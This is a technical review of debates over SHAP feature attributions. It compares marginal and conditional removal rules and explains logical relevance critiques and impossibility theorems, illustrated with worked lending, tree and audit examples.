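Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that models which behave identically on the data should get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ. They also object that marginal removal is a poor way to study a formula, because a neural network may behave wildly on inputs unlike its training data.

They tested both rules on artificial data with 20 features. Each data point had a hidden value of 0 or 1. In normal points, all the features were close to the hidden value, while in outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five were close to the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual points, identified the outliers perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. Under the marginal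 rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had very little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule made far fewer errors.

The marginal rule failed because it created new outliers. Combining values from a point near 0 with values from a point near 1 produces an unusual point, whichever features come from which. The marginal values may still describe the forest correctly, since it does flag such points, but they do not explain why the point being explained is unusual compared with the others. The test also gave the conditional rule an advantage, because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that had generated the data and did not have to estimate it.

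In another experiment, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten features. The average accuracy that each feature added across these forests agreed with its conditional Shapley value in the original forest. In theory, this is because if a model outputs the true probability of an outcome, the conditional payoff of a coalition is the true probability given the known features. For a very good model, conditional SHAP values therefore show how informative each feature is about the outcome.

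### Credit for features the model never uses

The first row of the table shows the drawback of the conditional rule. The mortgage gets 1/4 because knowing about it reveals the income, even though the model approves people on income alone. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with the same structure to argue that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition was a mistake and that the marginal shortcut they used in practice was correct.

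They argue that actual income may affect what mortgage an applicant can get, but the number in the income field of the bank's program affects only the program's output. Changing that number doesn't change the mortgage field, so its values should come from their usual distribution, whatever the income. This is the marginal rule, and it doesn't require a theory of how income and mortgages affect each other in the world. On this view, the person who earns $25,000 and owes $800,000 is only a test case for the program and doesn't need to be realistic.

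This is a good argument if the question is how the program responds to its inputs, but the experiments in the same paper add little to it. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured each method's error against the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, that product is exactly the marginal SHAP value, so the marginal rule was almost certain to have the smallest error.

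Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore.

The conditional rule can even reverse the apparent effect of a feature. In another of their examples, restated here as a loan score, a job adds 100 points and savings add 1. Applicants with both, with only a job and with only savings are equally common. The conditional SHAP value of savings is about +16.1 for an applicant with only a job and about −7.9 for an applicant with both. Savings appear to lower the score, although they add a point, because everyone without savings has a job. Learning that someone has no savings raises their expected score from 67 to 100. The marginal values, −0.67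 without savings and +0.33 with them, at least have the correct signs.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline rule, partly because the user can choose a baseline that suits the question. For example, if the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation can focus on things the applicant could change. But they concede that this rule is likely to construct unrealistic inputs, and that there is sometimes no obvious baseline.

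Conditional values also depend on which columns the explanation includes. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a bank lends only to people with both a job and savings, and half of applicants have a job and half have savings, independently of each other. For an applicant with both, the job and the savings get 3/8 each. If the data also record savings in a second currency, the conditional values become 5/12 for the job and 1/6 for each savings column. The bank's decisions are the same, but the total credit for savings has dropped from 3/8 to 1/3. Under the marginal rule, a column the model doesn't use gets zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

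Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal removal a catch-22. Conditional removal requires a second model of how the features are related, while marginal removal depends on behavior that has little to do with what the explained model learned from its data. They conclude that SHAP is unsuitable for explaining models except in narrow settings.

### Questions about the model and about the world

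In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) respond that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for explaining a loan refusal, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's model. They recommend conditional values when a biologist trains a model to find genes that affect a drug response, because the biologist does not care about that particular model.

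For the first case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal ranking puts the largest reductions first.

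The gene experiment is more informative because the correct answer did not come from either rule. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

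However, marginal values for an elastic net regression, which spreads its weights over correlated features, found the genes about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. This weakens the case for conditional removal when a scientist is free to choose the model.

The distinction also clears up a disagreement about discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about blaming a model for a feature that it ignores. Kumar and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that a model might ignore a sensitive feature but use a close proxy for it, as in redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain neighborhoods. Neither concern needs SHAP. The list of inputs shows whether the model takes a sensitive feature as input, and comparing decisions across groups shows whether its decisions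 follow that feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues discuss a linear model of mortality that left out body mass index. The conditional rule still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference, but they acknowledge that simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

Calling marginal values "true to the model" is too generous when features are strongly correlated. In the credit card example, they correctly separate the income model from the mortgage model, but they use outputs that never affect a real decision. They also give the "both" and "either" models the same scores, so they do not identify which formula the model uses. An applicant who sees a marginal explanation learns something about how the program would respond to edited inputs, which may not be what they wanted to know.

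### Recent recommendations

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about which rule to use. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, says that marginal values can be misleading when features are highly dependent, because the model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favors the conditional rule, arguing that the other two put too much emphasis on the model's algebra. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls conditional values standard. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal rule by default. Many users will therefore get marginal values without choosing them.

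*RelShap* (2026) offers a compromise for features with a known relationship. Suppose a salary determines a tax bracket, but the bracket does not reveal the exact salary. When the salary is known, the method fills in the correct bracket. When only the bracket is known, it draws the salary from the data, as the marginal rule would. In a linear model, this moves half of the bracket's marginal credit to the salary. The method never pairs the applicant's salary with the wrong bracket, but it can still pair the applicant's bracket with a salary outside it. It also gives the salary credit when the model uses only the bracket, so the dilemma remains in a milder form.

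For questions about the data, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging marginal SHAP values over many independently trained models. On a breast cancer dataset, this raised the agreement between repeated runs' feature rankings from 0.38 to 0.93 on their scale. Simply retraining with different random seeds and averaging the results reached 0.86. Like the elastic net, the method spreads credit over correlated features without using the conditional rule, but the averaged values no longer explain any one model.

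*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order. If retraining can turn the income model into the mortgage model, for example, a ranking that matches the model must reverse. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or tie the two features, as conditional values do. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

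Sarpong and Commey think the question of which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, and they propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that authors should report. Readers need to know at least the removal rule.

The choice between versions of Shapley values may matter less to people who use explanations at work. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions, including baseline, marginal and conditional ones, on 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, no version made participants' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident.

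## Credit given to features that do not decide the prediction

SHAP values can mislead even when they are exact and every input is realistic. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have published examples in which a feature that determines the prediction gets a SHAP value of zero, while a feature that has no effect on it gets a nonzero one. Every combination of feature values is equally likely in these examples, so the features are independent, and neither correlation nor the choice between marginal and conditional removal causes the problem.

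### A logical test of relevance

The three researchers judge SHAP values by a standard from logic. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

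In a simplified version of the earlier lending tree, each feature is either 0 or 1. The tree checks savings if the credit history is short, and the repayment record if it is long. It refuses an applicant with a long history, a poor record and good savings. The history and the record together guarantee this refusal, and no set of features guarantees it without both, so savings are irrelevant. An applicant with a long history, a good record and good savings gets the loan. That prediction has two abductive explanations. One consists of the history and the record, the other of the record and the savings, so all three features are relevant.

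Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, point out that the relevant features are also those in the minimal sets of changes that could alter the prediction. The refused applicant could get the loan with a better record or, oddly, a shorter history, without any change in savings.

### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest example, a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

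Here x₁ alone fixes the output, so it is relevant and x₂ is not. (With numerical outputs, one has to decide how large a difference counts. The paper sets the tolerance at 0.5, under which 3/2 would count as the same as 1 and x₂ would be relevant too. Any smaller tolerance restores the example.)

The payoffs are averages over the four equally likely inputs:

- nothing known: (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4
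- x₁ known: 1
- x₂ known: (3/2 + 1)/2 = 5/4
- both known: 1

The SHAP values follow from the two orders of arrival:

φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0
φ₂ = ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4

Learning that x₁ = 1 always brings the expected output to 1. This is a rise of 1/4 if x₁ comes first and a fall of 1/4 if it comes second, because x₂ has already raised the expected output to 5/4. The two changes cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of zero and x₂ gets all the credit.

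The same cancellation appears if we split the calculation by background input, since a marginal SHAP value is an average of baseline attributions.

| Background input | Its output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

So x₁ does have an effect, but it raises the output compared with one background input and lowers it compared with another. Using a single baseline would not reliably correct the ranking. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₂ gets twice as much credit as x₁.

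### Classifiers and smooth models

In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. Its decision tree predicts 1 for every honors student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students and 0 for the rest. An honors student in the sciences from an urban household has SHAP values of 0 for honors status, 0.08 for the household and −0.5 for the field of study.

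If the predictions for arts students without honors change from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2, the predictions for honors students stay the same. But this student's SHAP values become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, and honors status moves from last place to first.

Yes-or-no classifiers have this problem too, although they leave less room for adjusting the class values than the tree's numerical classes do. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a function that happens to be identical to the lending tree. Savings get a SHAP value of 1/8 for the refused applicant although they are irrelevant, and credit history gets 0 for the successful applicant although it is relevant. Similar functions exist for any number of features above two or three. No yes-or-no classifier with four yes-or-no features shows the complete reversal in the student example, where every relevant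 feature gets zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

Smoothness does not help either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct a family of continuous models with two features between 0 and 2. One member of the family can be written as

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1) × s

When x₁ is below 1, the slope s is 1 for x₂ up to 1, then rises to 8 as x₂ goes to 2. When x₁ is above 1, s is 2 for x₂ up to 1, then falls to 1. When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 for every value of x₂. At (1, 1) the four payoffs are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so the SHAP values are again 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂.

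This model has a Lipschitz constant of about 10.6, so the stability bound by Lin and colleagues applies to it. Small changes in the input therefore cannot change its SHAP values abruptly, but the values still credit the wrong feature by the logical standard.

### Counting guarantees instead of averages

Létoffé and his coauthors attribute the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula, and they replace that function in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Their version gives a coalition of features a value of 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For each order in which features can be added, all the credit goes to the feature whose addition first guarantees the prediction. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same kind of game in 1954 to measure voting power, since a coalition of voters either wins or loses.

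| Case | SHAP values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature tree at (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| Lending tree, refused applicant | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Lending tree, successful applicant | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

(The lending tree's features are in the order history, record, savings.)

A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Changing the numbers attached to other predictions, as in the student example, does not change the scores as long as those numbers stay different from the prediction being explained. The scores are never negative and add up to 1, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them exactly is NP-hard for some classes of Boolean circuit whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time.

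They also tried a milder change that works with existing SHAP software. It replaces the model's output with 1 where the prediction matches the one being explained and with 0 elsewhere, then computes SHAP values as usual. The features in the two-feature tree then get scores of 1/2 and 0. On six small decision trees with a total of 112 possible inputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But for a yes-or-no classifier, the change can only flip the signs of the scores, so it does not help with the lending tree.

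### nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling random orders of arrival. Checking a guarantee against all possible inputs would take too long for most models, so nuSHAP checks it against a recorded sample. A coalition gets 1 if every sampled input that shares its values also has the prediction being explained, so it gets 1 automatically when no sampled input shares them. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the guarantee covers only the sample.

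To compare the two programs, the researchers recorded the inputs that SHAP generated while explaining 50 test cases from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 MNIST digits. They gave nuSHAP the same inputs, then compared the top five features by rank-biased overlap:

overlap = Σ 0.5ᵏ × (share of the top k features that both lists contain), for k = 1 to 5

The table gives the average overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by absolute value. This is the fairer comparison because corrected scores have no sign. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random rankings, calculated from the formula.

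| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

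The two sets of scores agree better than chance on every dataset except MNIST, and on iris the agreement is high. Marques-Silva and his coauthors conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the scores, but that is true only of MNIST. They also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1. The highest possible overlap is 0.97, or 0.94 for the four features of iris, because that is what the weights add up to, and some test cases did reach those limits.

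The measure also depends heavily on which feature ranks first. Two lists that share only their top feature score 0.69, while two lists that differ only in the order of their top two features score 0.47. So an average of 0.4 could come from mostly similar rankings or from a mixture of good and bad matches.

Even very low overlap between the rankings would not show which one is wrong. The researchers say that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but they define a misleading score as one that conflicts with relevance. The comparison is therefore evidence against SHAP only if relevance is the right standard.

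The 2025 paper *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* gives some support to the view that the value function matters more than the weights. On every test case from two datasets, Openstack and Qt, scores based on Shapley's weights and scores based on Banzhaf's had an overlap of 0.97, which means they ranked the same top five features in the same order. The average overlap between these new scores and SHAP was only 0.10 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other.

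Speed is less of an obstacle than one might expect from the NP-hardness result. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per MNIST digit and SHAP took 281, although nuSHAP was slower on five of the smaller datasets. nuSHAP reused inputs and predictions that SHAP had already produced, so its times probably don't include running the model.

### How often this happens

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero SHAP value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12%, a relevant feature gets a value of zero for at least one input. These percentages make the problems look more common than they are, because one affected input is enough for a function to count. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of all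 the inputs.

They then trained decision trees on six public datasets and computed exact SHAP values for every possible input. The share of inputs in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3% to 59%, and was 31% across all 3,200 inputs. No relevant feature had a SHAP value of zero in any of these trees, so the most extreme failure, in which the deciding feature seems to do nothing, did not occur.

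All six datasets are artificial logic problems with at most ten features, so they are a poor guide to credit or medical models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds decision diagrams built from other public datasets. For two of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 23 and 49 of 200 inputs. In a decision tree from the same paper, a relevant feature got a SHAP value of zero. Such a count is impractical for a large neural network because the exact SHAP values and the relevant features are both too hard to compute.

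### Is a guarantee the right standard?

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a defense of SHAP by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who use it in their own research. He and Shaposhnik acknowledge its limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries in science and business. Létoffé and his coauthors reply that popularity cannot establish rigor. That is fair, and the defense doesn't address their examples. But a scientist who uses SHAP to pick genes for a laboratory test can tolerate some wrong rankings because the test will expose them, while a refused applicant who is given a SHAP explanation has no such check.

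A more direct defense is that SHAP values serve a different purpose, which is to explain why a prediction differs from the average. In the two-feature tree, the output is 1/4 above the average, and x₁ has no net effect on that difference. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the payoff, but a feature with a score of zero may still change some payoffs. Even so, Huang and Marques-Silva take zero to mean "no contribution", and many users would too.

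Credit for irrelevant features is often easier to defend. Suppose a bank requires a job, savings and a good repayment record, and half of applicants meet each requirement. It refuses someone who lacks only the good record. That lack alone guarantees the refusal, so the job and the savings are irrelevant. Their SHAP values are +1/12 each, and the record's is −7/24. The positive values correctly show that the job and the savings counted in the applicant's favor, which the corrected scores of 0, 0 and 1 leave out.

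Even some of the wrong rankings make sense on inspection. Huang and Marques-Silva single out an input from the xd6 dataset in which six relevant features rank below two irrelevant ones. A simple lending rule gives the same ranking. Suppose the bank has three lists of three conditions and lends to anyone who meets every condition on any one list. An applicant meets two conditions on the second list and none on the others. If each condition is independent and half of applicants meet it, the SHAP values are:

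- the unmet condition on the second list: −0.28
- each of the two met conditions: +0.08
- each of the six conditions on the other lists: −0.03

The corrected scores are 0.64 for the unmet condition, 0 for the two met ones and 0.06 for each of the other six. Both methods rank the unmet condition first. It is hard to see how hearing that the two met conditions helped would mislead the applicant, since they are the reason one more condition would be enough.

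Guarantees also have a weakness, because they ignore how likely each feature value is. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an earlier default unless they have at least one of nine special exemptions, each held by one applicant in 1,000. Half of applicants have a default, and all these features are independent. For a refused applicant, the default alone doesn't guarantee the refusal, because an exemption would have reversed it. Only all ten features together guarantee it, so the corrected scores are 1/10 for the default and 1/10 for the absence of each exemption. The SHAP values are about 0.498 for the default and 0.0007 for the absence of each exemption, which is a much better account of why the bank refused this person.

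The critics' strongest example is still the one in which the decisive feature gets a score of zero. Part of the remedy is to show the scores against individual background inputs as well as their average. A user who saw that x₁ received +1/2 against one background input and −1/2 against another would not conclude that x₁ had no effect on the tree's output. Létoffé and his coauthors would still object, since x₂ would keep its credit, but this remedy requires no new value function and little extra computation when SHAP already runs the model on each background input separately.

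## What attributions reveal about the model near an input

An applicant who receives SHAP values may want to know whether a little more income would raise their score and how far they are from the decision boundary. They cannot always work out either from the SHAP values, even when the model has only one feature.

Let the output rise with x up to 1 and fall after that:

f(x) = x, if x ≤ 1
f(x) = 2 − x, if x > 1

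The baseline is 0, where the output is also 0. At x = 1.5 the output is 0.5. Because there is only one feature, the efficiency axiom assigns it the whole difference, +0.5. Yet raising x from there lowers the output. If the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.4, this applicant gets the loan at 1.5 but would be refused at 1.7, where the output is 0.3.

The calculation has no sampling error and uses no unrealistic inputs, and the SHAP value changes no faster than the model does. The SHAP value correctly gives the difference between the output at 1.5 and the output at the baseline. But other models, such as g(x) = x/3, give the same value.

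| At x = 1.5 | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Effect of a small increase in x | output falls | output rises |
| Inputs that the bank approves | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 and above |

Someone who sees only the output and the SHAP value cannot tell which model the bank uses, so they can't tell which way the output would move or on which side the nearest decision boundary lies.

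### Sign and slope

Even for a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction. The SHAP value is the feature's weight times the feature's difference from its average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative SHAP value when it is below average. Dividing the SHAP value by that difference recovers the weight.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² to show that the sign of a SHAP value depends on the background data. For a person with x₂ = 4, a small increase in x₂ lowers the output at a rate of 8 per unit. The SHAP value of x₂ for this person is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, but +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8.

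This is a good warning against reading the sign alone, but the division resolves the problem in this example. With background averages of 3.5 and 5, the results are −3/0.5 = −6 and 12/(−1) = −12. Both correctly show that raising x₂ lowers the output, although neither gives the exact slope.

Dividing the attribution by the difference between the input and the baseline does not help with model f. The result is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, which is the slope of g. With one feature and a single baseline, this division always gives the slope of the straight line between the model's values at the baseline and at the input, regardless of the model's shape near the input.

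### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem extends to every attribution method with two common properties, completeness (also called efficiency) and linearity. Linearity means that the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For SHAP, the theorem covers the marginal rule.

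A user's question about a model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, can be treated as a hypothesis test. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that takes the attribution and returns yes or no. Its sensitivity is the probability that it returns yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it returns no when the true answer is no. Each is measured in the worst case, on the model for which that probability is lowest.

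A user who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q. The two add up to 1 whatever q is. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Models f and g have the same attribution, so any test that uses only the attribution, however sophisticated, returns yes with the same probability q for both. The correct answer is yes for g, so the test's sensitivity is at most q, and no for f, so its specificity is at most 1 − q.

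The theorem therefore needs such pairs to exist, and its richness assumption ensures that they do. The set of possible models must be varied enough that one can fix a model's behavior near the input and still change it elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

The proof builds the pairs by changing slopes outside the neighborhood of the input. Suppose the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The marginal SHAP value of income is then the income function at the applicant's income, minus its average over the background data. If a tenth of the background applicants have incomes far from this applicant's, raising the function by 1 at those incomes raises the average by 0.1 and lowers the SHAP value by 0.1, without changing the function near the applicant's income. One can therefore combine any local behavior with any SHAP value by choosing the size of the adjustment.

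Some of these adjustments would be extreme. To move the SHAP value from +0.5 to −0.5 in this way, the function would have to rise by 10 on the distant tenth of the background. If a model's output must stay between 0 and 1, changing it on only a tenth of the background can move the SHAP value by at most 0.1.

*VARSHAP* (2025) responds to the theorem by making the attribution local. It measures how much the prediction varies near the input instead of comparing it with the whole background, as SHAP does, so distant changes to the model no longer affect the attribution. This addresses the cause of the problem, but variance does not show the direction of a feature's effect. The models x and −x vary equally around any input, so an applicant cannot learn from a variance-based score whether to raise or lower a feature.

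### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well attributions can be used to answer such questions for networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They counted an attribution above a cutoff as a yes, tried 40 cutoffs on 20 examples, and plotted each method's specificity against its sensitivity. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on this plot.

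The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often lay close to that line. This matters more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody had designed these networks to defeat an attribution method. However, the evidence comes from only twenty examples, and the researchers present curves without a summary score for each method, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing SHAP did on average.

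### Which models an explanation rules out

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about local behavior. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's other predictions.

The definition of an informative explanation starts with a set of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one applicant reduces this set to the models that make that prediction. Learning the explanation reduces it further, to the models that would also receive the same explanation. Each of the two reduced sets can produce certain patterns of outputs on a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it excludes a pattern that the prediction alone allowed.

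This requirement is stricter than faithfulness. An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction agrees perfectly with the model, but it rules out no models that the prediction had not already ruled out. Ruling out a few more models is not enough either. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's income, but moving that split by a cent would leave every prediction in the sample unchanged.

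Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Their proof uses the fact that every mixed input contains at least one of the applicant's own values, so the SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. Another applicant will almost never match an income of $31,402.17 or a debt of $8,211.60 to the cent.

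A deep tree can therefore have a tiny leaf around each of 1,000 other applicants, with any outputs in those leaves, while its outputs stay unchanged for every input that shares a value with the first applicant. Its outputs elsewhere can be adjusted to keep the average the same. The first applicant's prediction and SHAP values then stay exactly as they were, whatever the tree's outputs for the other 1,000.

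The result holds even for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. Additive models are the best case for SHAP because they have no interactions to divide, so each SHAP value is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average contribution. But knowing that an income of $31,402.17 contributes +0.12 reveals nothing about the contribution of $31,500 if the function can jump anywhere between them.

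SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so if it must produce enough different outputs, it uses every leaf and has none left for adjusting its SHAP values. This information can be very weak. The argument requires a sample of about 64 applicants for a depth of 6 and about a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

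### What stable values add

A bank that cannot limit the depth of its model could instead specify a region around the applicant in which the SHAP values are guaranteed to be locally stable. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee makes SHAP values informative if the tolerances are small enough. The result holds even for trees of unlimited depth and for all continuous models, provided that their outputs lie between 0 and 1.

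Suppose the prediction is 0.70 and the features' tolerances add up to 0.10. Every prediction in the region is then between 0.60 and 0.80. If the bank's cutoff is 0.50, the decision boundary lies outside the region, which is useful for an applicant to know.

This conclusion uses the sum of the tolerances but not the SHAP values. The bank could have given the range of predictions directly, without SHAP. The theorem's condition is also loose, since the tolerances need only add up to less than the prediction or less than 1 minus the prediction. With a prediction of 0.70, tolerances that add up to 0.65 meet the condition, but the user then learns only that predictions in the region are at least 0.05.

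SHAP values can also look stable and still mislead about the effect of a feature. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, increasing only a heart patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk, even though the SHAP values of age rose with age among the patient and their 50 nearest neighbors. A doctor looking at a plot of those values would naturally conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older.

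A simple interaction can produce this. Suppose each extra decade of age adds 5 points to the risk score of patients without chest pain and subtracts 1 point from the score of patients with it. Half of patients have chest pain, independently of age. For a patient with chest pain, the SHAP value of age averages two effects. If age is added first, a decade adds the average effect, 2 points. If it is added second, with the chest pain already known, a decade subtracts 1 point. The SHAP value of age therefore rises by half a point per decade, while the score falls by a full point. The SHAP value of chest pain falls by 1.5 points per decade and makes up the difference, but a plot of the SHAP values for age doesn't show it.

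In an additive model, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, so the plot does show the effect of changing that feature. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for a local region. If the variance of each SHAP value is at most ε once its own feature is fixed, then an additive model can match the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and a remaining standard deviation of 0.01 in each SHAP value, the root mean squared error could be as large as 0.1, which would be too much for an applicant near the cutoff.

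### Collecting more explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that if trees can have unlimited depth, SHAP explanations remain uninformative even when collected for any finite number of people. A deep tree can match each explanation by changing its predictions in a tiny part of the input space.

People often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and drop features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can be unsafe even when the average is exactly zero. For data that lie on a ring in two dimensions, they used a linear program to find a model that depends on the first feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

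A smaller case works in the same way. Suppose a tax office scores people for an audit using income and home ownership. The data contain equal numbers of low-income renters, middle-income renters, middle-income owners and high-income owners. The model has the following outputs.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | 1 | 0 | −3 (nobody in the data) |
| Owner | −3 (nobody in the data) | 0 | 1 |

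For every person in the data, income alone determines the score, which is 1 for a low or high income and 0 for a middle one. Only the middle-income group contains both renters and owners, and owning a home doesn't change the score there. Yet the marginal SHAP value of income is zero for all four combinations of income and home ownership in the data.

For a low-income renter, the payoff is 1/2 with nothing known, −1 with income known, −1/2 with renting known and 1 with both. Income lowers the payoff by 3/2 if it comes first and raises it by 3/2 if it comes second. These changes average to zero, so home ownership gets all the credit. An analyst who dropped income for that reason would remove the one feature that decides the score.

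Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a simple repair: shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include low-income owners, for whom income gets a SHAP value of −1.5, so the model's dependence on income becomes visible. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that such shuffling could produce, the model does not use the feature on any of them. They also prove an approximate version for Kernel SHAP, in which a small average absolute score on shuffled data implies that removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. This holds even if Kernel SHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly.

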